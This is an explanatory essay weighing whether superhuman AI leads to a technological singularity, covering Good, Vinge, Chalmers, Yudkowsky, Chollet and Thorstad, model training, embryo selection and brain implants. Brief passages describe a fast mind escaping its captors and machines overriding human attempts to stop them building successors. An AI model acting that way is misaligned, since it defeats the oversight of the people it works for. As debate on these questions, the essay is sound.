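# Superhuman AI as a Route to the Singularity, and Whether AI Is Advancing Faster Than Ever

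## What do "singularity", "human-level AI" and "superhuman AI" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history, after which past experience would no longer be a guide to the future. It would come about when minds more intelligent than any human, most likely machines, took over science and invention. Mathematicians raised the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, and for decades it appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums. It has since moved into the technical literature. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, says that human-level artificial intelligence was once "far-fetched speculation" but that many of the largest AI organisations now hope to achieve it within a decade.

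Much of the current interest in AI comes from the claims that it is the most direct route to a singularity and that it is advancing faster than ever. Both claims depend on terms that people use in several incompatible ways.

### Three senses of "singularity"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, complained in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were combining separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted the ideas into three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

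The oldest of these meanings, accelerating change, entered print in an obituary, Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam, a mathematician, recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, about technology that progressed ever faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers have relied heavily on this remark, but it is a single sentence in Ulam's paraphrase, and nothing near it concerns intelligent machines. The sentence before it is about the possibility that people might one day lose their curiosity about science.

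The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made this idea a numerical forecast. He estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His singularity is the nearly vertical part of the growth curve. He granted that growth stays finite and that the curve has no mathematical break, but argued that unaided people would become unable to keep up. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), published in The Futurist, he therefore described the singularity as a period rather than a moment.

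In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge put less weight on speed than on the arrival of greater-than-human minds, after which "our old models must be discarded". He had first published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and that ordinary progress without such minds would end in a glut of riches that nobody properly absorbed. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said he chose the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

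Yudkowsky uses chess to explain the reasoning behind this event horizon. He argues that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, so nobody can foresee the choices of a mind smarter than their own. The example supports less than it seems to, because a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence who will win. Kurzweil also denies that the horizon is absolute, and holds that people can already make meaningful statements about life beyond it.

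The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good's idea is a mechanism, whereas Vinge's horizon is about how the result would look to people living before it. Good had some sympathy with the idea of a horizon too, asking "who am I to guess" about the principles that later machines would devise.

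Yudkowsky gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims are that technology helps produce more technology, that smarter minds would make the world stranger than new gadgets do, and that smarter minds could work on making themselves smarter. These support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends the historical curve of chip improvement to 2099 to predict what machines will be able to do by then assumes that the world after smarter-than-human AI is predictable, which the strong event horizon claim denies. They also assume that the curve will keep its old pace once such AI exists, which the strong intelligence explosion claim denies. A smooth trend in AI progress therefore cannot count as evidence for all three schools at once.

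"Singularity" also has a strict mathematical meaning, which is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Exponential growth never reaches such a point. If a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its own size, so that d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, it doubles at regular intervals but is finite on every future date. In hyperbolic growth, the proportional growth rate itself rises with *x*. If d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *kx*₀*t*), which becomes infinite at time *t* = 1/(*kx*₀). As Genewein and colleagues point out, only hyperbolic growth gives a singularity in this sense, and in finite natural systems frictions usually bend the curve into an S long before the critical date.

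In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) imagines machines of human-level intelligence that design computer processors. Each doubling of processor speed takes two years of the designers' own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings would take four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, as Chalmers says, but it does not obviously stop the process anywhere near human speed.

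Chalmers uses "singularity" for Good's mechanism. David Thorstad (2024), a critic of the whole idea, instead describes a "fundamental discontinuity in human history" that follows from that mechanism. It helps to separate cause and effect in this way, so from here on "singularity" on its own means the break in history that greater-than-human intelligence would bring about, and "intelligence explosion" means machines designing better machines at a growing pace. A break might come without an explosion, for instance if a single generation of very capable machines were enough to cause it.

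### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Many authors call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. "General" refers to the breadth of its abilities. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, but it isn't human-level AI because arithmetic is all it can do.

Definitions differ in which people they compare the machine with, and on which tasks. Genewein and colleagues require it to perform as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other standards. One is the ability to do "most economically valuable work" at human level or above. Another, common in surveys of experts, is the ability to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The most demanding requires a system to match or exceed the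 best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A machine might meet the median-person standard years before the most demanding one, so two people who give different dates for "AGI" may only be using different definitions.

The most concrete proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), compares machines with a well-educated adult. It scores them in ten areas taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on over a century of intelligence test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each area counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics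 and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

Those models are now old, and their scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The more lasting finding is that their abilities are uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call it. This unevenness makes the total scores hard to interpret, since the equal weights are a choice and a model that scores 57% is not necessarily 57% of the way to human-level AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds a profile across ten mental faculties and focuses on the weakest. A system that beats the median person on all ten belongs in a different class from one that falls short on even one, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten belongs in a higher class still. Even a careful definition can leave gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the test-based approach does not settle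 whether a machine only has to answer prompts well or must also act on its own initiative.

Some authors would stop measuring AI against humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools, and that human competence is an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees that human intelligence is not truly general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Others keep the human comparison but treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale, whose highest level is a system that can perform the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

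These objections count against the idea that AI will become human-level on a particular day. They are less of a problem for Good's argument, which requires machines that are very good at improving AI, even if they have some odd weaknesses elsewhere. It is harder to say how many weaknesses, and which ones, the machines could have before the argument fails.

### Superhuman AI, narrow and general

Superhuman AI far surpasses the best people across nearly all intellectual work. Chalmers distinguishes three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues offer a more concrete test for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years and the technology of 2010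 to work on a single problem, and it would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

By that standard, a system can be superhuman at one thing and still be far from superintelligent. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each outdo people in a single domain. Such narrow skill surprises people because human abilities tend to occur together; someone who can do research mathematics can nearly always remember recent events too. A machine's abilities depend on its design, its training data and the feedback its makers can supply. Go is easier to train a machine for than running a hospital department because it offers unlimited practice games, each with an undisputed winner.

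Recent language models are much broader than AlphaGo, but their abilities are still uneven. Genewein and colleagues list among current AI's achievements a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. They consider current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to count as human-level.

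Vinge also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind that runs faster. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could plan for a year while about half a minute passed for the captors, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. A strongly superhuman mind is a better kind of mind. Vinge could say little about it except that speed would not produce it, and he asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would "add up to any human insight".

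The dog example is a good argument that speed cannot replace every kind of ability. It is less decisive about human-level machines because people, unlike dogs, write things down and build on one another's work. Software also has advantages besides speed. Its owners can copy a trained system exactly, including its memories, run as many copies as their computers allow, and pass what one copy has learned to the rest. A large organisation of fast copies might well meet Genewein and colleagues' test, under which millions of instances working together count as one ASI, even if no single copy were a better kind of mind. It is unclear whether such an organisation would seem any different from strong superhumanity to outsiders.

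### How current models are made

Most of the systems in the current debate are large language models. Each is a network of simple mathematical operations whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers set these parameters in stages through training rather than writing them by hand.

In pretraining, the model receives a very large amount of text and other data and repeatedly predicts the next word fragment. If it gave the correct fragment a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1, about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5, and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Predicting text well requires a good deal besides grammar. For example, being able to do physics helps a model continue a worked physics solution. Much of a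 model's general knowledge comes from this stage.

Pretraining alone teaches a system to continue documents, not to solve problems on request. Developers therefore train it further, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The checker can be a human rater or another model, but the cheapest and most reliable checks are automatic, such as comparing a sum with its known answer or running a test that code must pass. These automatic checks are one reason recent models are strong in mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning also helps because developers are running low on good human text. Genewein and colleagues note that models might instead learn from data they generate by acting in simulations or in the real world.

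A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and checks results, so its performance can improve with more computation per question as well as more computation during training. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it take actions such as searching the web, running code or editing files. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next one, perhaps for hours.

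All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, running it or testing research ideas. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times, and better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". It is less certain how much this gain improves ability. If each further step in ability needs ten times the effective compute of the last, tenfold yearly growth produces steady progress without acceleration.

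### Two separate claims

The claim that AI is the most direct route to a singularity compares AI with other ways of reaching greater-than-human intelligence. One is intelligence amplification, which would raise human intelligence through biology, brain interfaces or close work with computers. Another is whole-brain emulation, in which a detailed computer model of a particular brain would think as the original did. AI could be the most direct route even if it advanced slowly, as long as the others advanced more slowly or faced obstacles that AI avoids.

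The claim that AI is advancing faster than ever compares AI with its own past, so it could be true even if another route to the singularity were shorter. In 1993, Vinge expected rapid progress in computer hardware to make superhuman intelligence possible within decades, but he still thought intelligence amplification "a much easier road" than pure AI. AI could also progress at a record pace and stop short of superhuman AI, or advance quickly in mathematics and software while other abilities lag. The phrase "faster than ever" is ambiguous too. Something that grows by the same percentage every year adds more each year than the year before, even though its growth rate never changes. An intelligence explosion would require the growth rate itself to rise because of what the machines contribute.

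## Why would machines smarter than people lead to a singularity?

The argument begins with Good's inference that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The inference has two gaps. First, it doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. If every machine improved on its maker by much less than its maker had improved on the one before, the series could stall a little above the human level. Second, it assumes that machines able to design better machines would do so. Most of the later debate concerns the size of the improvements.

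In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave a reason to expect the process to be fast. Animals often adapt to problems no faster than natural selection, which works by letting some variants live and others die. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what ifs" in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speed would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. He saw no reason why they would not invent even more intelligent minds, on an even shorter timescale.

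Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives figures for the first half of this comparison. A mutation that raises fitness by 3% needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. So a new kind of designer has greatly sped up design at least once. The comparison is a weaker guide to machines. People design faster than evolution because they can test ideas in their heads instead of trying every one in the world. A faster thinker would still have to try some ideas in the world, and its knowledge would limit how well it could test the rest in its head.

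### Three premises

Chalmers restated the argument in steps, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. His three levels of machine intelligence are "AI" (human level), "AI+" (above every human) and "AI++" (far above every human).

1. *Equivalence:* there will be AI before long.
2. *Extension:* if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification:* if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

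Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. The timing is looser than in most writing on the subject. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, so a close enough simulation of one should behave as the original does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Philosophers such as John Searle have objected that a simulated brain might lack real understanding. Chalmers sets that objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour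 alone, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He also acknowledges that evolution may have needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck, which would weaken the second argument.

The extension premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning procedure or train for longer. The language models of 2026 were made with machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept than it was in 2010.

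It would be a strange coincidence if human beings were at or near the upper limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second and that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. The firing rate concerns speed, which Chalmers does not count as intelligence, but the difficulty with multiplication suggests that evolution left plenty of room for better designs as well as faster ones.

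### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise needs the most support. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The new machine could then design one 10% more intelligent than itself, which could do the same. After about 48 steps, the latest machine would be 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. If the gains instead halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, machine intelligence would level off about 21% above that of the people who started.

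The thesis only has to hold for enough steps to reach AI++, and only within some family of systems that people can start.

The meaning of "10% more intelligent" is less clear. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore gives a second version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, where systems that have more of it can create systems that have even more. That ability must also be linked to others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The link can be indirect, because a system that is bad at some task may still be good at building systems that do it well.

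This version suits machines with uneven abilities and sets a lower requirement than Good's, which Yudkowsky thinks is far higher than necessary. Natural selection cannot write a computer science paper, yet it produced people who can. Yudkowsky's practical upper limit on what is needed is an AI that does computer science like the mathematician John von Neumann, but faster and with many lines of work in parallel. If even that AI could not build something better than itself, people could not either. Such an AI might still be bad at persuading people. Yudkowsky guesses that an explosion could begin well short of this limit, though he says the guess rests mostly on ignorance.

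Chalmers offers little direct evidence for proportionality. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this example covers only one moment, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Both criticisms succeed. One case from the 1930s and 1940s cannot show that gains will persist through dozens of generations of machines. The thesis is therefore unproven, though these criticisms do not show that it is false.

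Yudkowsky asks what return a mind gets when it invests its abilities in improving them. To show why the size of the return matters, he describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. As Fermi withdrew the control rod in stages, the neutron level at first rose and flattened out each time. Then he withdrew it far enough that each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and that tiny surplus was enough to double the level every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

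If returns are below the critical level, an AI might improve itself a little and stop. Millions of artificial von Neumanns might accomplish little more than one, because the easy discoveries would be gone. Around the critical level, AI would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy. Far above it, a single system could get far ahead of everyone else by rewriting its software or renting more computers. Yudkowsky looks to human evolution, not the reactor, for evidence about which case is real.

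### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky sees no sign in human evolution that intelligence gets drastically harder to improve as it rises. If it did, each step toward modern humans should have taken far longer than the last, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

His second clue is the size of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with fewer neurons, and extra thinking brought little benefit, evolution would favour a smaller brain to save energy. Instead, as humans evolved, their brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better "software" seems to have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Evolution got these results without changing its own method, whereas an AI could use each gain to find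 the next.

This is good evidence against the strongest form of pessimism, the view that every modest gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware. It is much weaker evidence for an explosion, because it comes from one lineage, measures success in surviving offspring rather than design ability, and stops at the human level. Yudkowsky himself says it reveals very little about the size of the returns.

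Yudkowsky also considers a more troubling possibility, that much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may come from language, which lets knowledge build up across individuals and centuries. A species can cross that threshold only once, so a smarter machine might gain nothing comparable. He answers that people may be barely over the threshold. They cannot hand over a complete skill or make a thousand copies of Einstein, and the printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing. He then concedes that the first small amount of sharing may be worth more than all later improvements to it. The best-known objection to the intelligence explosion is also mainly about how much of human achievement comes from brains and how much from accumulated culture.

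### Is intelligence in the brain or in the culture?

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet accepts part of the standard argument, since he thinks civilisation as a whole may eventually create AI more intelligent than any one person. But he rejects the amplification premise, because he denies that such AI could then create something greater than itself, "no more than any of us can".

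One of Chollet's arguments would, if correct, undermine the idea of general intelligence itself. The "no free lunch" theorem implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet infers that every intelligence is specialised, as an octopus's is for being an octopus. Yudkowsky replies with the example of Laplace's simple rule for predicting coin tosses, which starts at even odds and adjusts after each toss. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a chance of one in six. The rule adapts to the bias of any coin and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. A person is more general than the rule because they also notice when heads and tails simply alternate. Neither would have an advantage in a universe without patterns, but ours has patterns, so one method can be more general than another in every sense that matters here. In 2017 Chollet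 could also point out that existing AI systems did only narrow tasks, such as playing Go or labelling images, but language models have since made that evidence obsolete.

His argument from upbringing is harder to dismiss. Children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities, and a clever person born 10,000 years ago had little knowledge or technology to build on. Chollet concludes that a superhuman brain in today's world would achieve about as much as a smart contemporary person. If intelligence alone were enough to achieve more, he argues, people with very high IQs would already have exceptional power, and most do not. Boaz Barak (2017) agrees in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* that intelligence alone has rarely made anyone influential.

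Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike to show what much greater intelligence could do. Nobody has ever had a brain 100 times the normal size or 10,000 times the normal speed. The smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that no primate could reach the Moon. This is a strong reply, because Chollet uses tiny differences within our species to predict the effects of enormous differences beyond it.

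Yudkowsky also grants that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but he sees no reason why it must need decades. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, began with no human games and surpassed the world's accumulated skill at Go in three days. That refutes any general rule that a machine cannot surpass what a culture has learned. Go, however, can be played entirely inside a computer, whereas a program that studies the ageing of human cells has to wait for the cells to age. AI research falls somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but can take weeks and cost a great deal.

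Chollet argues that the self-improving loop already exists. People use books, mathematics and computers to make better books, mathematics and computers, yet in his view progress has been only linear. Better brains, he argues, would improve just one more part of a system with many others. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of tools. Chollet's loop is a loop in techne. Every technology in history came from brains of essentially the same design, so the historical record cannot show directly what would happen if brains improved along with tools.

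Past progress offers some hints, and the participants interpret them differently. Barak thinks science has been accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next, and he expects the acceleration to continue without any need to simulate geniuses. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames bureaucracy. He also cites the exponential growth of world economic output as a counterexample to Chollet's claim that bottlenecks always prevent such growth.

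Yudkowsky considers whether brains are a bottleneck by imagining AI researchers who think a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress might become about 50 times faster. The number is invented, but it is hard to dispute that progress would speed up. Chollet's argument gives good reason to expect progress to speed up much less than thinking does, but it does not show that progress would not speed up at all.

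### Do the problems get harder faster than the designers get better?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sensible concept and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption that growth would then accelerate and keep accelerating. Accelerating growth often slows. A famous 1960 model fitted world population growth up to then and implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He argues that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not supplied the strong evidence it needs.

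Thorstad expects a slowdown mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up the pace by using far more labour and money. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

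This is a real challenge to proportionality, because a 10% better designer may face a problem that has become 20% harder. But the chip example supports Thorstad less than it seems to. By his own figures, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, while research effort rose only 18-fold over roughly the same period. Yudkowsky points out that the engineers who achieved this had brains that never got any faster. If they had been running on the chips, part of each improvement would have gone straight back into research effort.

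Thorstad could answer with another of his objections, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. If that pattern also holds for the ability to do research, most of the hardware gain would be lost before it could improve the next generation of chips.

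One difficulty with this is the choice of scale, which Chalmers had already identified as a weak point in his own argument. Chess ratings are built so that a given gap always corresponds to the same chance of winning, whether the players are beginners or champions. A steady climb in rating therefore means beating one's former equals again and again, and calling that "linear" is partly a matter of convention. The other difficulty is that progress comes from better programming as well as better hardware. According to Yudkowsky, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating about 500 points above that of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power. Still, Thorstad fairly asks his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially and would also support their argument.

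Thorstad adds that one bottleneck can hold up an entire process. If nine-tenths of a calculation becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot be sped up, the whole calculation runs only ten times faster. New chip factories take years to build, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He also suggests that software may be close to the best achievable performance, though algorithmic efficiency has been improving about threefold a year, with little sign of such a limit so far.

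Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent agent, unlike a uranium brick, looks for ways around whatever is slowing it down. It would improve its software or rent existing computers before waiting for a new factory. This makes an early burst of progress more plausible, but it doesn't help much once the quick improvements run out. Yudkowsky's scenario makes the further large assumption that by then the AI will be clever enough to invent much faster ways of manufacturing.

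Part of the disagreement is about speed. Thorstad argues against the idea that machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, as in forecasts of months, days or even minutes. If intelligence doubled every two years, he notes, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, which he considers too slow for most versions of the hypothesis. It would be fast enough for Chalmers, for whom "soon after" means within decades. Bottlenecks that prevent an explosion within days may therefore still allow one that takes decades.

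### From superhuman machines to a break in history

Even if all three premises are true, they only establish that there will be vastly superhuman AI. A singularity also requires that these machines use their abilities, and that those abilities matter for more than designing machines.

Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle. People might decide to prevent the next step, or the machines might not want to take it, either because their makers built them that way or because they saw that creating a successor was against their interests. Chalmers thinks a single machine that badly wanted to build a better one may be enough to overcome this if it came first. If it came later, other machines of similar ability might keep it in check.

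The case for unpredictability doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of a modern air conditioner to someone in 1517. That person could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. Minds that quickly discovered many such principles would produce solutions that people could not recognise as solutions beforehand. They would only have to be well ahead of us, and they might get that far even if their intelligence stopped growing early.

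Nobody in this debate has a good estimate of how far that is. Thorstad cites two proponents who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times human intelligence. Reaching that level would take dozens of 10% improvements, so the proportionality thesis would have to hold at close to full strength. For Vinge, the creation of greater-than-human minds was already the essential event, so his view depends mostly on the equivalence and extension premises, which Chollet and Thorstad largely don't challenge.

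## Is AI a more direct route than enhancing or copying human minds?

In his 1993 essay, Vinge listed four ways the first minds to surpass ours might arise, and building machines from scratch was only one of them. Engineers might build computers with superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. He used the term "intelligence amplification" mainly for work on networks and interfaces.

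Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human mind. Adding to a working mind ought to be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building all of it into a machine. He thought amplification was already under way in 1993, when a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

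Vinge's reasoning has held up only in part. Evolution did solve hard problems, but it left no record of how the brain is designed, and nobody can pause a brain, replace one part and restart it. Vinge also assumed that AI developers would have to understand the mind before they could build one, but machine learning let them skip much of that work. Language models even got some of the head start that Vinge thought only people would have, because they learn from what people have written.

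The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the routes at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) and added whole-brain emulation to the list. How direct each route is depends on how far it can go and how long people must wait between improvements.

### Selecting embryos

Embryo selection is the biological route closest to practice. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A computer then gives each embryo a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest score first and, if the pregnancy fails, tries the one with the next highest.

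Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. If predicted scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten embryos will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings' predicted scores, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. Each additional embryo adds less. The best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so ten times as many embryos add only about 7 more points.

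The 11.5-point gain depends on a very good predictor. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and about half of the relevant genetic variation occurs between siblings. If a genetic score explains a share *r*² of the population's variation in IQ, the standard deviation among siblings' predicted scores is roughly 15 × √(*r*²/2). For this to reach 7.5, as the 11.5-point gain requires, the score would have to explain half of all variation in IQ. The independent researcher Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, estimates from data available in 2016 and 2017 that common genetic variants can explain a little over 33%, which limits the gain to about 9 points. Predictors in 2014 were far below that limit. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, mentions a genetic study that could predict 2% of the variation in education and IQ. At that accuracy, the best of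 ten embryos gains about 2 points. Better predictors raise the gain towards 9 points, but it is reduced because some of the ten embryos will not lead to a birth.

The child then has to grow up. If a generation takes 25 years and everyone uses the best possible predictor, average IQ would rise by 9 points per generation, or 3.6 points per decade. Without any selection, average scores rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century, possibly because of better nutrition and schooling. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years.

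Iterated embryo selection would be faster because it avoids waiting for children to grow up between rounds. A laboratory would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less. Ten rounds of 9 points each would add 90 points in five years, but the real gain would be smaller, because selection uses up the variation it relies on and a score based on ordinary people may fail for very unusual genomes. Bostrom thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived. The main obstacle, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Even if a laboratory managed this tomorrow, the first children would need about two decades to become researchers.

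Companies already sell the simple version, embryo selection. USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes several that help IVF patients choose embryos with a lower risk of disease, and one that also ranks embryos by predicted cognitive ability. Researchers who modelled choosing among ten embryos found that the reduction in disease risk was usually very small and highly uncertain.

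### Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records the electrical activity of brain cells, and software translates it into commands. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 users by January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that surgeons in London operated on seven people between October and December 2025 in a trial for paralysed patients.

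Engineers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options every second is 10 bits per second. Tesla North puts an able-bodied person with a mouse at 8 to 10, and several Neuralink users have exceeded that range. Others type 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and the company is aiming for 140, about the speed of conversation. *Think Fast*, from the rival company Paradromics, reports more than 200 bits per second for the company's implant, but this was on Paradromics' own benchmark, so the figure is not directly comparable with a patient's control of a cursor.

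This is a great gain for someone who cannot move, but almost none for someone who can already use a mouse. Vinge expected this difference, since he thought 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients but that adding a fast new channel to a healthy brain would be far harder. He suggested that it might work if the electrodes were in place while the brain formed in the embryo, and proposed trying this in animals. In people, this would again mean waiting for a child to grow up.

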